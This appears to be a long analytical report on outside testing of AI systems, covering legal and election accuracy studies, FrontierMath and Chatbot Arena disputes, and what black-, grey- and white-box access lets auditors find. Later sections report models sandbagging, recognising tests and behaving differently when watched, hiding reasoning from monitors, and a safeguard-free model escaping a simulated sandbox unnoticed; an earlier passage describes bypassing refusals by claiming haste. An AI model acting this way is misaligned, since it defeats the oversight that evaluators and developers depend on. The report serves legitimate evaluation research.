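Dahn, replying for Thomson Reuters, then objected to the questions instead of the product. Dahn wrote that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask, and that the company's own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Magesh and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard questions and did not present their rates as an estimate of everyday errors. They pointed out that only the companies know what lawyers ask. The tools also did badly on general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, so the choice of questions probably explains only part of the gap between the two results. Dahn did not publish the company's questions or define accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap the questions explain.

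LexisNexis objected that it had released a second generation of Lexis+ AI in late April, just after the tests. The peer-reviewed version of the study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), has the same headline rates for the 2024 tools. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study does not cover the companies' newer products, LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel.

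*VLAIR* (2025), a later test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, avoided the dispute by testing each product only with its maker's approval and only on tasks it was designed for, so participants could not easily say that it had tested the wrong thing. Vendors could also withdraw before publication. The test put 200 questions from law firms to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, whose answers were 78 to 81 percent accurate. However, the vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to take part, and *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, a trade press article, noted that all the market leaders were missing. The results therefore cannot show whether the LexisNexis and Westlaw tools have improved.

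Courts still catch lawyers and litigants relying on false AI output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that has recorded AI hallucinations in 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them in 2026. In October a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Voting questions in autumn 2026

Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, to test seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers used common searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as prompts. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that they had collected 151,872 answers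 about 63 close races by late October.

In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9 percent of all answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were inaccurate or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied an equal share of the sample, the other four averaged about 7 percent. Claude's errors included registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

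On 2 November, NPR reported the results and the companies' replies, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had run part of the test through the developer interface (API), which lets other companies' software send questions to the model. The nonprofit replied that it had separately checked Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them comparable.

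Anthropic's objection is plausible. Aciman also said the company had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve replies to people who ask for voting advice. Software that uses the API does not automatically get those instructions, so its answers can differ from the website's. But Aciman said only that safeguards "may" have been inactive, and did not say which of them would have corrected a wrong deadline. The nonprofit's comparison addresses the objection directly, but it was internal, so readers can't see how many questions it covered or how similar the "comparable" results were.

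Another test that year also placed Claude well behind ChatGPT. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put voting questions about ten states to six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. This makes it less likely that the autumn result was a fluke. It cannot settle the argument over safeguards, because these researchers also reached Claude through an API, which they warned may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer product. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) included a similar warning about its own election test.

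NPR also ran its own smaller test. It got around several chatbots' refusals to recommend candidates by saying that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI replied that such an experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to any claim about how often voters receive lists of recommended candidates, but it does little to weaken NPR's narrower finding that a user could get one after two or three prompts.

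### Why the same model gives different answers

A chatbot is a model with other software around it. The developer adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that may include today's date or tell the model to send voters to an official website. A search tool can fetch current pages, and a filter can block or replace an answer. A programmer using the API may get none of these or have to switch them on. Without search, the model relies on what it learned in training, which may include the previous election's deadlines.

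The search method alone can make a large difference to a legal research tool's error rate. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested GPT-5 with two search methods on questions about European data protection law. With the first method, 20.1 percent of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support, compared with 36.2 percent with the second. The order reversed when the researchers counted only claims that the material contradicted, with 10.7 percent for the first method and 5.3 percent for the second. A buyer would therefore have needed more than the model's name or a single error rate to choose between the two systems.

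Suppose a tester asks 100 voting questions of a model made by Corvid, the invented developer. Through the API without search, the model gets 30 wrong. Corvid objects that its safeguards were off. The tester repeats the questions through the API with search on, and the model gets 12 wrong. In Corvid's own app, it gets 11 wrong. Corvid was right that the first figure misrepresented its app, but nearly all of the difference came from the lack of search rather than the missing safeguards.

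The 30 wrong answers would still matter to people who use other companies' products built on the API. A town council that put Corvid's model on its website without search might also give residents those answers. An API test becomes misleading when the tester presents the result as what people see in the app.

### What a tester should record

To make a result checkable, a tester needs to record enough for someone else to run the same test:

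- the product, the exact model version, and whether the tester used the app or the API
- the date, and the user's location and language
- the system prompt and settings, as far as the tester can see them, and whether the model actually ran a search
- every prompt and full answer, with its citations, any earlier conversation and the number of attempts
- the correct answer, where it came from, and the rules for scoring

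De la Fuente and colleagues came close to this. They kept each answer with its sources, logged whether the model had searched the web, and offered the full data to other researchers on request. But they asked each question only once per model and language, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. Repeated runs would show how much of a gap between two products, or between an app and an API, is due to chance.

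Testers cannot get some of this information. Magesh and colleagues saved every answer and gave the dates of their tests, but they could not see which passages the legal tools had passed to the model. They also noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during the study, but could not tell whether the underlying model or the software around it had changed. A developer that withholds such details has little reason to criticize a tester for omitting them.

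### When the objection is sound

A developer's objection that the tester used the wrong configuration is sound if the tester tested one product but drew a conclusion about another, and the difference could plausibly have caused the errors. The first Stanford comparison was open to this objection when read as a ranking of the two companies' general research tools. The objection is weaker if the developer names a difference but gives no reason to think it mattered.

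Ask Practical Law AI is not a tool for researching case law, and Thomson Reuters' three refusals of access did not make it suitable for a test of that task. But because of the refusals, the company bore much of the responsibility for the mismatch, and the researchers' duty was to say plainly which product they had tested and why.

The developer is usually better placed to settle the dispute because it can run the same questions on the configuration it considers right and publish the answers. Anthropic could do this with the nonprofit's voting questions, using the website's instructions and safeguards as they stood in October. The nonprofit could publish its comparison of the two interfaces question by question. Matching totals would not show that the interfaces perform alike on each question, because both could get 20 out of 100 wrong but miss different ones.

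## Benchmark results and undisclosed arrangements: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

Even when a tester chooses the right product and records every setting, a published score can mislead if the developer read the questions beforehand or published only the best of many results. Two arrangements of this kind became public between December 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and could read most of the solutions. Meta and a few other large developers had tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and could leave the weaker scores unpublished.

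### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model answers by submitting a short program that produces a number or formula, which Epoch's software checks. Epoch leaves nearly all the problems unpublished to keep them out of training data.

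The best models at the time solved about 2 percent of the problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25 percent. The same day, with OpenAI's permission, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking the company for its support. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems.

Epoch AI explained the arrangement a month later, after critics raised it online. According to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could read the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It had asked for that permission before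 the benchmark's November launch but received it only in time for o3.

The contract explains only part of the secrecy. Epoch acknowledged that it was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and that many of them did not know. Some critics thought mathematicians would have refused to write problems for a company building ever more capable models.

OpenAI could have trained a model on the solutions. It could also have tested each experimental version on the problems and kept whatever changes raised the score, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test their models. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used them to guide o3's development, but outsiders could not check either statement.

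Epoch intended the 50 withheld solutions as a safeguard, since a model that did much worse on those problems than on the rest would look suspicious. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. Romer was right that withholding only the solutions is a weaker safeguard than using questions OpenAI had never seen, because a company could hire mathematicians to solve 50 problems. But testing a model that runs on its developer's computers requires Epoch to send the questions there, so a benchmark of this kind can keep its questions from a developer only until the first test.

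Epoch said its communication should have been "more systematic and transparent", and Besiroglu added that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. In its notes on later tests, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch disclosed that xAI had paid it to evaluate Grok 4 in July 2025, that it had signed no NDA, and that it publishes all results.

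### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10 percent, less than half the announced figure, as BusinessGhana reported.

The model had changed since December. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for speed. The December version also used more computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 passed 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did much more computing on each question before answering. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The two tests probably also used different problems, with 180 from November 2024 in OpenAI's and 290 from February 2025 in Epoch's.

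A score of about a quarter on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If the larger set included all of those and o3 failed every added problem, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16 percent. The new problems could therefore account for much of the gap but probably not all of it. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's test, so it could not tell how much each cause contributed.

The gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions, because a model that had memorised them would need little computation to repeat them. BusinessGhana also noted that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score. But the headline figure described a system that customers could not use.

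### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because visitors write the prompts, there are no fixed questions for a model to memorise. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and a group called LMSYS launched the site in 2023. Its operators later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena.

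The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players of online games. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual scale, if A and B are the two models' scores:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of its battles, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51 percent. The software finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that have never been paired if they have faced the same opponents. The method assumes that each model's votes are a fair sample of its performance, which is not true when a developer collects several samples and picks one.

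LMSYS's policy, first published in March 2024, let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels (LMSYS, 2024). Once a model had enough votes, LMSYS told the developer its score privately, shared up to 20 percent of the votes, and took the model off the site. The developer could also withdraw the model early. The policy did not mention testing several versions at once.

### Meta's 27 private variants

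When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version on Arena's leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. The version that people could download was different. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. LMArena added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

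Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for questions about images. Google had tested 10, and academic laboratories none. The researchers identified the private variants by scraping about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025; the full study used about 2 million. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they had begun investigating because a Cohere model seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

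"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that developers received very unequal amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Each battle can give a developer a new prompt from a real user to train on. OpenAI's models had received about 20.4 percent of all the data and Google's 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34 percent of battles. The highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3 percent. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

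To test whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Increasing the share from zero to 70 percent raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had mainly learned to do well on Arena's prompts.

The researchers asked LMArena to publish every private score and limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three per developer at a time. They also wanted it to retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores, and list every model it removed.

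### LMArena's rebuttal

The Logic reported that LMArena told critics private testing "doesn't mean the leaderboard is biased". LMArena responded more fully in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never used private testing before it submitted variants for their study. LMArena also denied having an unstated policy, saying that its rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules allowed private testing, but a developer could not have learned from them that it could test 27 variants at once.

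LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9 percent, not the 8.8 percent it attributed to the study by Singh and colleagues. The figures differ largely because the study counted open-weight models separately from "fully open-source" ones. Its figures for the two groups add up to 38.6 percent.

LMArena confirmed that it showed visitors the best models more often to improve their experience. This is a sensible way to run a website, but it also gives more data to the companies already in the lead.

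**Training on Arena data.** LMArena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions, with answers judged by an AI instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that ArenaHard scores closely track Arena scores. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, so their ArenaHard experiment cannot show how much such a model's Arena score would rise.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error overlapped. This is true, but a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

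Singh and colleagues reported in one passage that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation. In another, they gave a figure of about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the advantage would shrink as new votes came in.

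### How much the best of many scores adds

The advantage can be estimated without either side's simulation. Suppose that Corvid, the invented developer, tests N variants that all have a true score of 1200. Each measured score differs from 1200 by a random error with standard deviation s. If Corvid publishes only the highest score, then on average:

published score − true score = s × m

Here m is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a model that wins half its battles against opponents with well-established scores, s is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. This makes s about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

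| Variants tested | m | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each, Corvid would publish a score of about 1222 for a model whose true score is 1200. A rival that tested only once would usually rank below it, even with a better model whose true score is 1210. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the advantage is 14 points. That is close to LMArena's estimate of 11 and far from 100, so LMArena was right that the study's simulation exaggerated the effect. But an advantage of this size can still move a model several places when its competitors' scores are close together.

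New votes reduce the excess. If Corvid's chosen variant gets 2,000 more votes after release and the site pools them with the first 1,000, the excess falls from 22 points to about 7.

LMArena also argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model. This is partly true when the variants differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points around 1200. The best of 27 measured scores would then average about 1230, but the variant that achieved it would have a true score of about 1213, so about 17 of the 30 extra points would be luck. The remaining 13 would reflect a better ability to win Arena votes, which is what Meta had customised its experimental Llama 4 to do.

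### Disclosure rules in 2026

Arena still permits private testing. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy of 30 April 2026, allows any developer to test several variants before release, subject to capacity, and Arena shares the results with the developer privately. If the developer releases one of the tested models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this label to September 2025. LMArena had earlier proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes for developers that tested more than 10 variants in parallel, but the 2026 policy gives no number.

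Other changes address the Llama 4 episode and some of the study's complaints. A developer that wants a model listed on the leaderboard shortly before public release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the listed one until it can test the public version. Arena also lists retired models publicly, and it now weights votes so that models do not gain or lose from how often they appear.

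Arena has not adopted the proposals to publish every private score or set a fixed limit on private variants. There could be many unpublished scores, since LMArena had run more than 300 pre-release tests by its second anniversary in 2025, compared with about 400 public models. Even if Arena published only the number of variants behind each release, readers could estimate how much of the score might be due to luck.

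OpenAI's special access to FrontierMath also continues, but Epoch AI now discloses it. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement. Epoch also lists its larger donations, including $70,000 from the funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath.

The 2025 scores are now obsolete. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems, and in June 2026 it corrected 135 of them and removed the other 12. The errors probably went unnoticed partly because the problems were secret and few outsiders could examine them. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88 percent that month on the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest level, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

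Epoch has also tested a system without letting its developers see the problems or the system's work on them. For *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a test of an AI system for mathematical research, Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves. The system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time. The score was not directly comparable with those of other models, because the developers had set no limit on how much computing the system could use, while Epoch's standard test limits how much text a model can process on each problem.

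## What black-box, grey-box and white-box access let a tester find

In nearly all the tests described so far, testers sent a model a legal question, a voting question or a mathematics problem and scored its answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case that this kind of black-box testing is too little to support strong claims about safety. As far as outsiders knew at the time, companies had never given invited testers of the leading commercial models more than black-box access and some documentation.

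The paper's main objection is that a language model accepts too many possible inputs for testers to try more than a tiny fraction, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot separate the model from the filters around it. If they ask the model to explain itself, the explanation often does not match how it reached its answer. Three of the 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which would gain from deeper access. Google took nearly the opposite position in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

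*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, because its results reflect how the system would really behave and it carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

### Queries alone

Queries can reveal a failure, as they did in the Stanford test of legal research tools, but they are much worse at showing that there isn't one.

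Suppose that Tern, the invented laboratory, wants to know whether Corvid's model will approve fraudulent payments. It runs 300 tests and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then:

chance of 300 clean runs = (1 − p)^300

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is 0.0099, or just under 1 percent. Tern can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 percent of such tests. But if customers use the model a million times a day, a rate of 1 percent means 10,000 bad approvals a day. Tern cannot tell from this test whether the true number is zero or several thousand.

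As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean runs. To bring it down to one bad approval a day, Tern would need about 3 million clean runs. This estimate assumes that Tern's prompts resemble the customers' requests. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

### Output probabilities

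A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picking one. An ordinary user sees only the words it picks, while a tester who sees the probabilities can also measure how close the model came to answering differently.

Suppose each of Tern's tests ends with the model writing "approve" or "reject", and Corvid lets Tern see the probability of each. The probability of a wrong "approve" is one in a million on 297 prompts and 2 percent on the other three. If Tern ran each of the 300 prompts once, it would have about a 94 percent chance of seeing no bad approvals. But the probabilities show an average failure rate of 0.02 percent, or about 200 bad approvals a day at a million uses a day. Tern can now estimate the failure rate instead of only setting an upper limit on it, and it knows which three prompts to study.

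*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving testers output probabilities because they provide more precise results from fewer runs. They remove the random variation between runs on the prompts that Tern chose, but not the risk that Tern chose the wrong prompts. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of "approve" also depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run. And an agent's failure may be spread over hundreds of steps, with no single word whose probability a tester could look up.

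Some developers have shown users these probabilities. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to work out unpublished details of a model's size and design that ordinary answers would not have revealed. Charnock and colleagues cite that result as a security risk of this kind of access.

### The raw chain of thought

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the ability, declines to use it, or underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). The final answer may look the same in each case, but the raw chain of thought can help a tester tell them apart. Charnock and colleagues cite one of METR's 2025 tests of an OpenAI model as an example.

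Reasoning text is becoming less dependable as evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much without writing it down can leave important steps out of its reasoning text.

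Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving out particular content when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study tested such omissions only under explicit instructions and gives no data on how often they happen in ordinary use.

### When the model suspects a test

Clean results are also less reliable if the model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being watched. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute's study found models sometimes did this.

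Suppose that Corvid's model suspected a test in 288 of Tern's 300 clean runs (96 percent), and that it behaves well whenever it suspects one. Those 288 runs show only how it behaves under suspicion. The other 12 support a failure rate below about 22 percent, not below 1 percent. Tern would probably miss this problem if it saw only the final answers.

A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, and it may also raise that possibility when handling real customers' requests. A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in the role of research assistant at a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers separately studied whether the models could distinguish a test from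 real use and whether they tended to do so.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes two risks of models recognizing when they are being tested. A developer might release a model with too few safeguards because the model hid a dangerous ability. Or a company might let a model act on its own in a sensitive setting because it behaved well in tests, even though it would not behave well outside them.

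### Versions without refusals or filters

If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester can't tell from the refusal whether it could have helped. Testing a version without refusals or filters shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

The UK institute's study included such a test, in which researchers asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitoring program watched the models' actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model, which the institute called DERWENT without naming its developer, did so in 32 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most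 complicated actions.

The 45 percent figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64 percent of the total. When asked to escape, the model therefore did so unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The 45 percent figure is better evidence of what it can do. The refusals also show that a model may still refuse after its safeguards are switched off. To measure its full ability, a tester would want a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

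Testers can also examine the filters themselves. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US government institutes several versions of their filters, with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses, so that the institutes could find others.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but does not show, and how little extra training brings them out. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful training examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Querying the original models would not have shown how fragile that training was.

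Fine-tuning tests are most relevant to models that other people can retrain, because the weights are public, the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, or someone has stolen the weights. OpenAI's retraining experiment on gpt-oss addressed the case of public weights. NTIA's *Facilitate appropriate access to AI systems for evaluation*, part of a US government report, quotes an argument that auditors need resources to match the advantages of a motivated outsider who has a model's design and weights. Because fine-tuning changes the model, the results show what someone could turn it into rather than how the product behaves for customers.

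### Activations and weights

Activations, a model's internal values, can show a tester information that the model computed but didn't include in its output. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose a tester worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With queries alone, the tester can only compare pairs of answers. With activations, the tester can train a small program, called a probe, to predict the user's politics from them. If no probe can do it, the model probably doesn't have the information it would need to tailor its answers this way, though a better probe might find it.

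Probes have shown that language models represent space and time internally. Researchers who could intervene in the internals of open-weight models have also found harmful behaviour that input-and-output testing missed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers looking for deception now need such access because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. A probe might, for instance, detect sandbagging that the model never mentions in its reasoning text.

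Most of this evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model. The methods would plausibly carry over, but models that are larger and better at recognising tests may be harder to interpret.

### Training data, documents and staff

Even the weights do not show why a developer made its choices or what it already knew. Researchers who examined widely used public training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Tracing such material from a model's answers would have been very hard.

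Documents also save time. Fine-tuning a large model properly depends on settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months finding, and an outsider without them could easily fine-tune it badly and underestimate what it can do. The developer's test results help outsiders choose tests that the developer has not run. Staff can explain things that testing the model would not reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model internally.

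Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version comes too late for some risks. It says such tests could not have caught the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking to become an embedded evaluator at the time.

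### The proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level covers access to the model, information about it and time for testing, and includes everything in the level before. They intend the levels to clarify what counts as the "appropriate" access that developers should provide under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

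| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, raw chain of thought, versions without refusals or filters | Basic facts, such as the system prompt and topics left out of the training data, plus how the filters work | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Output probabilities, fine-tuning, the filters' responses | A detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
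| AL3 | Full access to activations, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester sets | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | Releases that depend on the test results |

Researchers use these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw chain of thought and to versions without refusals as black-box, because the tester still only sends and reads text. Many others call both grey-box. Casper and colleagues classed fine-tuning as white-box, but Charnock and colleagues later put the simpler kind at AL2. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box access" alone what a tester could do.

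Many testers get less than even the lowest level of access. For example, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues still think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, because its security risks are small and existing safeguards can handle most of them.

### What developers fear, and the replies

Developers most fear theft of the weights, and keeping the weights on their own computers does not entirely remove that risk. An outsider could reconstruct parts of the model from some combinations of internal values, so a developer has to consider what each request could reveal when combined with earlier ones.

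Reasoning text raises a different problem because a rival could use it to train its own model, and long worked solutions teach a model more than bare answers do. A few hundred transcripts would be of limited use for this, but a long evaluation can produce far more. Testers who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest tester could use a version of the model without refusals for a real attack.

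One reply is to let testers analyse the model without holding a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an interface would run a tester's analysis on the developer's servers and return only the results. In another version, the tester would develop the analysis on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for serious auditing.

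Alternatively, testers could work on the developer's premises, in a secure room on company computers, with accounts that expire automatically and no wireless connection for outside devices. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Under the same rules, a company could let testers read reasoning text but not take it away. Brundage and colleagues also describe "clean teams", people who see confidential material but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions.

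Casper and colleagues argue convincingly that developers' own employees may carry more secrets to competitors than auditors would, because developers constantly hire researchers from one another. This argument does little to address the fear of theft by criminals or foreign governments.

Working on the developer's hardware also reduces the tester's privacy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do. A company that can watch a test on its own machines can learn the questions and train its next model to pass. Epoch AI faced a version of this problem with FrontierMath, and a secure room would make it worse unless the developer also agreed not to watch the tests.

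### METR's two security incidents

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing a model can see what it writes.

The access key that METR lost in March was on a personal cloud server where a researcher was running AI agents. The researcher had built the server's software with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check. The key had no spending limit, and over three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice at first because its tests normally use models heavily and produce odd errors.

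In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to the most advanced models. METR had mistakenly exposed an endpoint on its public website, and a flaw in it could have let the hackers read unpublished data. The database behind the endpoint contained some sensitive model outputs that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers tried the endpoint only in passing, and METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

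This account gives developers reason to worry. METR's written rules did not prevent either mistake, and METR learned of both the May attack and the hole in its website from outsiders. The data at risk in May included material from METR's "sensitive" category, which covers the outputs of private models and hidden chains of thought. Developers are most reluctant to share this kind of material.

The incidents also support the testers' case. The researcher whose server the attacker entered had no sensitive access, so the separation between ordinary and secret work held. Nothing in METR's account suggests that METR held any model's weights, so a successful attack would have been far less serious than the theft of weights, which developers fear most. The account is METR's own, though an outside security firm checked its findings on the March theft. METR also made minor wording changes after showing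 a draft to several AI companies.

On balance, the episode is a better argument for controlling where sensitive material is kept than for refusing testers access. If testers had read the private outputs on the developer's computers, METR could not have put them in the wrong database. After May, METR moved its public services onto systems separate from its internal ones and hired a head of security.

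### Access without good evidence

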